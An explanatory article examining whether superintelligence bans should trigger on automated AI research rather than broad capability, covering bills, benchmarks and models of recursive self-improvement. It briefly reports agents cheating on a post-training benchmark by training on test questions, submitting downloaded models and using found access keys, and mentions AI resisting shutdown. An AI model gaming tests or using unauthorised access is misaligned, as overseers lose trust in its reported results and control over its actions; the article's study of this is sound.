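# Automated AI research as an early trigger for banning superintelligence

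## What superintelligence bans forbid, and why they might apply too late

A superintelligence ban is a law or treaty that forbids anyone to build artificial intelligence (AI) that exceeds human performance across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet, but supporters want governments to prohibit it in advance because they doubt that people could control it once it was running. Most proposals use a breadth trigger, which means the ban begins to apply when a system matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. A research trigger would depend on a narrower ability, and the ban would begin to apply when AI can do, or is doing, a stated share of the research that improves AI.

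### Who wants a ban

The idea gained a wide following in October 2025 with the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The letter calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. More than 71,000 people have signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, they include five Nobel laureates, the two most-cited scientists in history, and public figures from both the left and the right.

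Their reasons range from lost jobs and civil liberties to human extinction, but legislators give most weight to the argument about control. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the letter, made this argument in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. He wrote that scientists have no technical means in sight of controlling systems more intelligent than people, and that such systems, unlike nuclear weapons, could improve and copy themselves and resist shutdown.

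Bills followed in September 2026, first in Britain, where the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted the text with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*). More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to back it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused, though *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) found it open to narrower measures on national security risks. Bills of this kind very rarely become law without government support.

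US Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Some safety campaigners were also wary of it. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but asked for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

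### How the texts define their target

The one-sentence demand in the Statement on Superintelligence does not define superintelligence. An introductory note does, by describing the systems leading AI companies hope to build as ones that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A system could beat most specialists in most subjects and still not meet this definition.

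*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, sets a lower threshold. The bill would make it illegal to develop or deploy a system that meets either part of its definition. The first part covers systems whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A system can therefore qualify by matching people across that range, without surpassing them at everything. The second part covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for instance by overthrowing the U.S. government. Reporters have paraphrased the first part differently. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes a system that beats people in "most domains or tasks", while Cappelletti describes one that exceeds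 human cognitive ability, without mentioning range. For a system with a few weaknesses, whether the ban applies could depend on whether the definition says "a broad range", "most" or "essentially all".

Section 3 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* does not require a system to have broad abilities. It covers an AI system that can do "serious damage" to British security through its power to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police). In principle, a system with fairly narrow skills could meet this test, while one that outperformed people at most office work might not. The closest American counterpart is the disempowerment limb. Both depend on what a system could do to a state or a population, which an inspector cannot safely find out by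 letting the system try.

Both bills also restrict things that fall short of superintelligence. The American pause would start at once and cover any system trained with 10^25 or more operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). This threshold limits compute, the processing power that developers use to train AI, run it and test research ideas. It is a rough proxy for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and it becomes less accurate as the frontier advances, because more ordinary models exceed the fixed number. Compute appeals to regulators because people can count it, but two systems trained with the same amount can differ a good deal in what they can do.

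The American bill comes closest to a research trigger in its list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", any one of which would make a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. Some of the six concern deceiving people, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, or a system's modifying its own functions. The first, as quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development". The clause sets no numerical threshold, and Del Schlangen, the bill's critic in Reason, argues that existing systems already satisfy it. The sponsors wrote in a press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen is less certain about the words "greatly accelerate". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI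 models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of improving AI: producing ideas, writing code, running experiments, training models and interpreting the results. *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from Georgetown University's CSET, calls it an especially consequential case of AI in science. Section 6 of ControlAI's draft bill also includes generating training data, designing reward mechanisms and developing specialised chips, but it requires the AI to act with "material autonomy". An AI does so when it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research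 and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. Under section 14, anyone who intentionally pursues such research would commit an offence with the same maximum penalties as building superintelligence, which are life imprisonment for an individual and, for a company, the greater of £18 million and 10% of worldwide turnover. The British offence depends on what people intend to do with a system, whereas the American precursor clause depends on what the system can do. A laboratory whose staff approved every stage in advance would therefore not commit the British offence, even if its AI did nearly all of the work.

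Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is narrower than automated AI research. It means that AI systems design and build their own more capable successors, which then do the same. A model that rewrites training code for a team of engineers is doing automated AI research, but the process becomes recursive only when the improved model takes over producing the next one. Casar posted "Ban RSI" in November 2026 and has since spoken of a "skinny bill" on RSI that might win Republican votes. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. Reason notes that the bill uses the phrase once and doesn't define it. Other drafts use different wording, including a bill from Representative Ro Khanna and a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit.

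### Uneven abilities and the 17-of-20 case

This wording would matter less if AI reached human level in every subject at about the same time, but its abilities are uneven. The chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997 could do nothing else. Present models are far more general, yet a model can still excel at one task and fail at another that most people would consider easier. This is partly because developers can improve a model a great deal through training where they have many examples and a quick automatic way to check answers, as in programming and much of mathematics. Progress tends to be slower where it takes months to find out whether a decision was right, or where skilled people have never written down what they know. A capability gap is a kind of task at which a system still performs worse than skilled people.

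AI research is partly on the favourable side of this divide. Much of it is programming, and many experiments return a score within hours or days. Choosing which experiments should get compute is harder to train for. Even so, a system could plausibly become very good at AI research while remaining mediocre at something else.

Suppose a regulator divides mental work into 20 fields and tests an AI system in each. The system performs above expert level in 17, including software engineering, mathematics, law and AI research. It falls below expert level in the other three, say face-to-face negotiation, teaching young children, and managing a large organisation over several years. A law against AI that exceeds people at all tasks would not yet apply to this system. Its developer could legally keep training it, sell access to it, and run thousands of copies, some of which could work on the three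 remaining gaps. If that work succeeded, the system would meet the legal definition only when it passed the twentieth test, and by then the AI that the law was meant to prevent would already exist.

A ban on development can take effect somewhat sooner, because prosecutors can charge people for what they are attempting. ControlAI's section 7 covers people who intentionally work towards superintelligence or recklessly disregard the risk of producing it. But if the law defines superintelligence as superiority in every field, the prosecutor has to show that the developer was aiming for that or ignoring a substantial risk of it. The developer can answer that its staff were fixing a weakness in a commercial product, which may be true.

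The existing texts would treat the 17-of-20 system differently. It falls outside the description in the Statement on Superintelligence, unless someone reads "essentially all" loosely. It probably falls within the first limb of the American bill, since 17 fields out of 20 are a broad range on most readings, and it also displays the research precursor. Under the British bill, the system counts as superintelligence if it could overpower the authorities of the state, regardless of the number of fields. Its developer commits an offence much earlier, by setting it to do AI research without human approval at each stage. The complaint that a ban would apply too late is therefore strongest against a text that requires superiority at everything and has no rules on precursors.

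### The case for a research trigger, and two objections

Advocates of a research trigger want to replace or supplement the breadth trigger with a rule that applies once AI can do, or is doing, a stated share of AI research, whatever the system's weaknesses elsewhere. In the example, the ban would begin no later than 17 of 20, and earlier if the system mastered AI research before some of the other fields. This is meant to gain lead time, the interval between a system meeting the trigger and the arrival of the system the ban exists to prevent. One objection is that the ability is hard to measure. AI research is a bundle of activities, and a system may do some superbly and others badly, so a legal test could be vague, easy to game, or already met on the day it becomes law. Another objection is that automated research may not bring general superiority much sooner. In the economist Benjamin Jones's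 model of how AI affects research (Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*), the gain depends on the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks, the slow steps that hold back the rest. If the bottlenecks are strong, a research trigger could forbid useful systems long before the danger was near. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues instead that soon after full automation, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and that AI would then progress much faster than it does today.

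## How a system good at AI research could close its other gaps

The idea that a capable machine could build a more capable one goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

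Good's machine already exceeds people at everything, so a trigger based on breadth of ability would already cover it. The argument for a research trigger is that a machine good at designing AI but poor at some other things will lead to AI that is good at those things too. This needs evidence, because skill at research does not guarantee skill at, say, teaching, whereas Good's machine could design better machines almost by definition. The system would help to produce a successor without some of its weaknesses, through the same research that an AI company's staff do now. It need not rewrite itself, as the term "self-improvement" might suggest.

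The argument has four premises:

1. The system can do most of the work of AI research.
2. Its remaining gaps are of a kind that AI research can close.
3. Someone will use it to close them.
4. This will happen faster than a law can respond.

If all four hold, a law triggered only by broad capabilities will apply too late. The first three concern whether the process can happen, and the fourth concerns how fast it would be.

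### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is the most detailed public account from inside a company. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Claude is also very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison with the researcher is more informative than the figure of 52.

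In a second, more open-ended exercise, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) work on an AI safety problem, which was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing only as well as the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

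AI's weak point in research is choosing what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong path and asked Claude to suggest a better next step. A second Claude, which was shown how each session ended, rated Claude's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated Claude's suggestion better only about 20% of the time. People still supply most of the research taste, meaning judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust.

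These are Anthropic's figures about its own product. Scientific American noted that Anthropic called for a pause days after filing confidentially to go public, and quoted Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". Even allowing for exaggeration, the first premise looks close to true at Anthropic when measured by volume of work, but weaker when measured by importance, since a good choice of direction may be worth more than a thousand well-run experiments. Anthropic replies that breakthroughs are years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

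### Closing one gap, step by step

Tax work is a gap in current models. *DAYJOB*, a test from Surge AI, which sells training data, gives agents 50 professional tax assignments spread over 1,789 files. They have to search a client's records, notice issues the client may have missed and produce reliable work. The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of attempts. A pass requires meeting 95% of the grading criteria, so some failures may be near misses.

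To close this gap, a developer first has to find out what goes wrong. The model might overlook a document, for example, or apply last year's rule. The developer then builds a large set of practice assignments, different from those in the test, with a way to grade each answer automatically. Next, the developer needs examples of good work, which it can buy from accountants or collect by having the model attempt each assignment many times and keeping the attempts that pass. Training on these examples makes the model more likely to produce similar work. The developer then tests the new version on unseen assignments, checks that its other abilities have not got worse, studies the remaining failures and repeats the process.

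AI agents can already do much of this on small models. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents do post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. In each run, an agent gets a raw ("base") model, a target test, internet access, one high-end Nvidia chip and ten hours, but no training data or starter code. With four base models and seven target tests, each agent faces 28 combinations. Another AI model checks for cheating, and any run it flags gets only the base model's score.

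In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, at writing Python functions. The base model solved none of the 20 problems in a first check. The agent searched the web for training data, wrote a training script and added a filter to keep test problems out of the data. Its first attempt used 203,178 examples and timed out less than halfway through. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again. After it traced an evaluation error to a missing configuration file, the model scored 28.7%. A last round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for the agent.

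Agents can also do part of the work of building the practice tasks. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, had agents search recent conference papers and an existing testing platform for usable datasets. They found 547 candidates, got 315 running with a working grader, and kept 281 after removing tasks that had unreliable scores or failed to separate a strong model from a weak one. The agents were converting material that people had already made, which is easier than inventing practice tasks for a skill that nobody has written down.

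Gao and colleagues then tried to close a gap in research ability itself. They recorded frontier models working through the tasks, kept 324 sessions that showed sound practice and ended in a measurable improvement, and trained two smaller open models on them. The larger model's score on PostTrainBench rose from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8 in the same set-up. The model completed a training run in 15 of the 28 combinations before this training and in all 28 afterwards. The experiment was not recursive, because nobody used the improved model to train its own successor.

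### What the scores show

Rank and colleagues compare agents with the "official" versions of the same four models, which the models' makers post-trained. They weight each of the seven tests by 1 ÷ (official score − base score) and scale the weights to add up to one, so the overall score tracks the average share of the gap between base and official scores that an agent closes. In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2, which is 36% of the way from the base models' 7.5 to the official models' 51.1.

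By November *TrainExplorer* (2026) had reported a score of 39.0, or 72% of the distance. TrainExplorer is a team of agents built on the Chinese model GLM-5.2. One agent draws on a library of more than 300 papers to propose a change, another carries it out, and a third works out whether it helped. They change one component at a time so they can tell what caused an improvement. The same model scored 31.7 in Claude Code, an ordinary coding tool, so better organisation alone accounted for more than seven points.

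| Target test | Base models | Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | *TrainExplorer* (November) | Official models | Share of distance covered by November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools | 1.5 | 75.9 | 92.0 | 85.0 | 108% |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 41.0 | 78.5 | 87.0 | 87% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 25.5 | 31.8 | 36.2 | 84% |
| Programming | 12.8 | 24.7 | 59.0 | 71.5 | 79% |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 18.8 | 30.9 | 43.3 | 63% |
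| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 34.7 | 70.2 | 48% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.0 | 11.4 | 29.2 | 35% |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 | 72% |

Rank and colleagues found that the base models score 18.1 without training if the prompt contains a few worked examples, so much of the early gain came from teaching a model to answer in the required form. Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own runs. The comparison with official models is uneven. Their makers used thousands of chip-hours and an agent used ten, but the makers were building general assistants, while the agent trained its model for a single test.

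A bigger doubt is whether the result extends to frontier models. The models being trained had at most about four billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the agents training them were far more capable. An agent can find existing datasets for such a model or have a larger model teach it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used a larger teacher in ten of its 28 runs, and the big gains on creative writing often depended on one. A developer working on the world's best model has no stronger teacher to use. PostTrainBench is therefore good evidence that agents can carry out the steps, but much weaker evidence that the steps would teach a frontier model something no model can yet do.

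Developers also need to protect the grading from the agents. Rank and colleagues caught some of them training on the test questions, submitting a finished model downloaded from the internet as their own work, and using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. A developer who leaves agents to close a gap unsupervised might see the score rise without the gap closing.

### Which gaps are easy to close

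Mathematics is the clearest example of how much automatic checking helps. A program can verify a formal proof line by line, so a model can learn from an enormous number of attempts without a mathematician marking any of them. In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, and had already helped to solve long-open problems. The same model passes only 4.8% of attempts on Surge AI's tax assignments.

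An automatic check is not enough, though, because the method works best on skills that a system already has in part. Competition mathematics has exact answers, yet TrainExplorer made the least progress on it. A model learns from its successful attempts, and a very small model hardly ever solves a problem of this kind. Gao and colleagues met a similar difficulty when they trained a model on examples of agents' successful work. The agents rarely achieved a measurable improvement on hard mathematical tasks, so few good examples survived the filter, and the trained model stayed weak in that area.

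Experts can judge answers in tax, legal drafting or medical advice, but programs usually can't. Developers instead pay experts to write grading criteria and have another model apply them. This is slower and more expensive than checking answers with a program, and the model being trained may learn to score well without doing better work. Privacy adds to the cost because the most useful examples are in client files and hospital records. Still, these are mostly problems of money and access, so a company determined to build a competent tax model probably could.

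The hardest gaps to close are those where real-world results take a long time to arrive. Anthropic concedes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. The three missing fields in the 17-of-20 example differ a good deal in how long their results take. A developer can stage thousands of negotiations between AI models and score the deals, although the face-to-face part would need people. Teaching young children needs trials with real children, their parents' consent and months of waiting to see whether the children have retained a lesson. Managing a large organisation for several years produces only one result per organisation, at the end of that time. Simulation can help, but someone has to check it against real cases, which means waiting for their results.

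Research might get around some of these limits by producing a model that learns better. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways AI systems could repeatedly improve themselves. Agents could improve their own algorithms and so become better at improving algorithms, or models could generate training data, learn from it and then generate better data. If either produced a model that could learn a new job from a few weeks' experience, as people do, scarce data would matter much less. Clymer and colleagues call both ideas speculative and are highly uncertain that either would bring rapid improvement.

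In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) took the way models were being trained as a sign that a human-like learner was far off. A supply chain of firms was building environments for models to practice individual skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this approach would be doomed if a human-like learner were close. In November 2026 Patel announced that he now expected much faster progress, largely because of what had happened in mathematics.

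The second premise is therefore strong for gaps where work can be graded quickly and cheaply, and weak for gaps where feedback is slow. But a system can still be dangerous if one gap never closes. A ban that applied only to systems superior in every field would never cover a system that hadn't learned to teach young children, however powerful it became in the other 19.

### The objection that breadth comes from deployment

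Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute this argument's assumption that AI will master research first and everything else afterwards. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that research requires too wide a range of skills for that. Of 14 tasks that a medical scientist performs, they judge that six require abstract reasoning alone, including only one of the five most important. The others require handling samples, operating equipment, working with colleagues or managing long projects. By the time AI can do all of that, they say, it will already have taken over a large share of more routine jobs. They also expect progress to come mainly from more compute, because new ideas are of limited use without experiments to test them.

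The objection can also extend to data. Much of what a good manager or negotiator knows is not in textbooks, and the likeliest way to collect it is to put AI to work in those jobs and record what happens. On this view, AI would gain broad ability through wide deployment, and a data centre full of automated researchers would soon run short of this data. If broad ability arrives before full research ability, or together with it, a breadth trigger set at a sensible level would already apply, and a research trigger would not start the ban any sooner.

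Part of the case does not apply to AI research, because AI researchers work almost entirely on computers and do not handle toxic materials as medical scientists do. Erdil and Barnett looked at 12 research occupations, but they used GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, to sort the tasks. Their figure for research's share of American labour productivity growth since 1988, about 20%, helps to predict where AI companies will earn their money but has little bearing on whether a system could become dangerous.

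Mistakes also matter less in AI research than in most work. If 99 experiments fail and one works, the researcher keeps the one that worked, whereas an accountant who got nine in ten returns wrong would lose their clients. That may be why Claude models write most of Anthropic's code while the best of them still fails about nine in ten tax assignments. AI companies have other reasons to automate this work early. Researchers are expensive, few regulations restrict automating their work, and the companies understand the job better than any other and have detailed records of it.

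None of this refutes Erdil and Barnett's claim, which is about full automation, and people still choose the research directions at Anthropic. But a trigger set at a lower share of the work does not depend on full automation. The point about data is harder to answer. A developer with many customers can collect examples of failure from them and have automated researchers turn those into practice tasks, but gaps of this sort would then close only as fast as customers supplied the data, however many automated researchers the company ran.

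### Who would close the gaps

The third premise needs the fewest assumptions, because companies are already paying to remove their models' weaknesses. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) puts the prize at a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion annual economic output, and adds that governments fear a rival will gain a decisive advantage. Clymer and colleagues expect competition to push companies to hand most of their software research to AI agents once the agents can do it. Erdil and Barnett believe ordinary office work is worth more than research. If they are right, that supports the premise, because developers have good reason to use their automated researchers to close the remaining gaps in office work. Since each step improves a product, this can happen without anyone involved wanting superintelligence.

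Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Clark is well informed, but he also has a stake in the industry.

A developer could decide to hold back, but the premise holds if even one with a capable system and enough compute carries on. Anthropic says that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, but that a pause by one company would mainly change which company is ahead. Some of the methods are already public. Gao and colleagues, including researchers from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, have released their code and training data.

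## How much automated research would shorten the time to general superiority

The fourth premise is that automated researchers would close a system's remaining gaps too quickly for a legal response. Nobody has yet seen a fully automated AI laboratory at work, so estimates of how fast they would do so rest on simple models of research, a little data from AI companies, and signs of acceleration in 2026 that experts interpret differently.

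### The slowest part of the work

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with one task following another. AI can take over the tasks that fill 90 of those days, and it does them 50 times faster. The 90 days shrink to 1.8, the other ten stay as they were, and the project takes 11.8 days. Research has become about 8.5 times faster. In general, if a share *f* of the work runs *s* times faster, the whole runs

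1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster. Programmers call this Amdahl's law. When *f* is 0.9, even an AI that finished its tasks instantly could not make the project more than ten times faster, because ten days of work at human speed would remain.

Beyond a certain point, a developer therefore gains more by widening what AI can do than by making it quicker. Raising *s* from 50 to 100 increases the overall speed-up from 8.5 to only 9.2. With *s* still at 50, automating half of the remaining human work, so that *f* is 0.95, increases it to 14.5, and at 0.99 it reaches about 34. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this difference into an economic model, in which each advance in technology lets the same chips supply more AI research and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

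The share *f* refers to working time under the old methods, so Claude writing 80% of Anthropic's code does not mean that *f* is 80%. Staff also spend time choosing experiments, waiting for training runs and checking results. Anthropic expects human review to become the next bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude produces it.

Even a tenfold limit on the speedup would leave legislators little time. At 8.5 times the old pace, five years of progress by human researchers would take about seven months.

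### What feedback adds

The formula treats the AI as fixed, but the research is meant to improve it, and a better AI does better research. Models of this feedback depend heavily on one number, *r*, the returns to research effort. When the total research ever done doubles, software quality (how much useful work a developer gets out of a given set of chips) rises by a factor of 2^*r*. If *r* is 1, doubling the research doubles software quality. A lower *r* means ideas are getting harder to find, usually because researchers have already found the easy ones.

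Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips never changes. Each time software quality doubles, the next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research, but the same chips now do twice as much research per month. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, but slows down if *r* is below 1, even though AI is improving itself.

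The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times better.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 87 months | 321 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2 months | 38 months |
| 2.0 | 0.71 times | 8 days | 20 months |

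Lowering *r* from 1.2 to 0.7 lengthens the time needed for ten doublings from about three years to nearly 27. Full automation would probably shorten the first doubling too, since a developer could suddenly run far more researchers than it had employed. If research jumped to 8.5 times its old pace, every total in the table would shrink by the same factor. Ten doublings would then take about four and a half months at an *r* of 1.2, and 38 months at 0.7. Progress could therefore be very fast for a few years even with an *r* below 1, which rules out endless acceleration. In the first version of *Updates from METR report* (2026), the Forethought researcher Tom Davidson estimated that full automation would raise the pace to two to three times today's, even without any further acceleration. Six days later Davidson changed this to "much" faster.

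The table applies only to a laboratory that has automated all of its work. If a tenth of the work stays with a fixed number of people, research can never run more than ten times faster, however good the software becomes. Each doubling still needs more research than the last, so the doublings soon take longer, even at an *r* of 1.2. Starting from the tenfold limit, the first four doublings, a 16-fold improvement in software, would take seven months, and all ten would take about 20 years.

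Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call such episodes "growth spurts" and consider them very likely, because AI will help with some parts of model training more than others. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, if the low-level code that runs on the chips already achieves 50% of the performance the hardware allows, AI can at most double that performance.

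### Estimates of *r*

During steady growth, *r* equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers can estimate it from historical data. Daniel Eth and Davidson did so for Forethought in March 2025. One analysis found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months (with a plausible range of five to 14). Another found that the cost of running models of equal ability had halved every 3.6 months, though cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins explained some of the decline. Eth and Davidson chose an intermediate estimate of six months. They judged that research effort had probably grown more slowly than software efficiency, which puts *r* above 1, and concluded that the first systems to automate AI research fully could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, on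 the same chips.

Cunningham and colleagues get a different answer from slightly different numbers, assuming that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes *r* exactly 1. The other published estimates they list for efficiency growth range from 1.5 times a year for small models, through 2.5 times for frontier models, to ten times when every stage of development is counted. If effort still triples, those rates imply an *r* of about 0.4, 0.8 and 2.1. The historical data are therefore compatible with either a slowdown or an explosion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also finds the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain, because of weak data and badly specified models.

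The table also relies on the assumption that software twice as good does twice as much research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that relationship separately, measuring ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one score. They estimate that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points. With *r* at 1, progress sustains its own acceleration only if each extra point makes research at least 1/6.5, or 15%, more productive. They estimate from the speed-ups engineers report that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. At 9%, and with nothing else growing, each doubling would take about a third longer than the last, which is close to the top row of the table.

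The 9% is a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it has been rising. Cunningham and colleagues published it in September 2026, before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Davidson inferred from this estimate that each ECI point now brings much more research labour than he had thought. He considered this moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, but wrote that it "could still go either way".

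### The compute objection

A developer with a million automated researchers would still have to test their ideas on a limited supply of chips. Experiments already take most of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training of models it released. If experiments are the scarce input, adding researchers would mainly increase the wait for chips.

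Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, turned this objection into something they could estimate. In their model, software quality *A* improves at the rate

*θ* × *A*^*φ* × *F*(*K*, *L*)^*λ*

where *K* is research compute and *L* is research labour, human and artificial. The exponent *φ* captures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder, *λ* allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and *θ* is a constant. The *r* of the simple model is *λ*/(1 − *φ*). The function *F* combines compute and labour into research effort, and its key property is the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, firms use *σ*% more compute per worker. When *σ* is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute. When it is below 1, each input needs the other.

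When *σ* is one half, *F* becomes the bottleneck formula again, with compute in place of the human tenth. If compute has a weight of 50%, an unlimited supply of researchers only doubles the research effort. Any *σ* below 1 imposes such a ceiling, and an explosion on fixed chips then requires *φ* to exceed 1. A *φ* above 1 would mean that discoveries make further discoveries so much easier that even a fixed team of people could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If *σ* is above 1, the condition for an explosion is that *r* exceeds 1.

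They estimated *σ* from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and found two opposite answers:

- When they measured compute by the raw number of operations, *σ* came out at 2.58. Compute and labour are then good substitutes, and compute need not stop an explosion.
- When they counted how many experiments near the size of a frontier model a firm could afford, *σ* came out at −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

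The split arises because a computing operation became cheaper while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. Over the period, firms spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If the price of compute is measured per operation, this suggests that firms were substituting compute for labour, but if it is measured per frontier-sized experiment, it suggests that they could not do without compute.

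Neither figure is very reliable. The sample has 27 observations, one per firm per year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They warn that the estimate based on frontier experiments could be badly wrong if that ratio changed. They describe their robustness checks as agreeing with the main results, but when they calculated the price of compute another way, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. That is below 1, but too close to it to be sure that the true value is also below 1.

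How much time automated research would save depends heavily on whether researchers need experiments at frontier size. Forethought argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more of them as research advances. This holds for experiments of a fixed size. But a developer would also use the better algorithms to train a stronger frontier model on the same chips, and an experiment at the new frontier would take as large a share of the chips as before. Developers could avoid this limit by learning from small experiments. If results from runs one-thousandth the size carried over reliably, a developer could do a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu point out that people already extrapolate this way, so automation removes the limit only if AI gets better at it than they are.

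Some algorithms help small models little and large models a lot, so small experiments understate their value. A laboratory with fixed compute would never reach the scale at which the next such algorithm becomes useful, and past progress, made with ever larger models, would overstate what the laboratory could achieve. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson accepts the point but expects the effect to be small. He guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for growth in compute to inflate the figures much.

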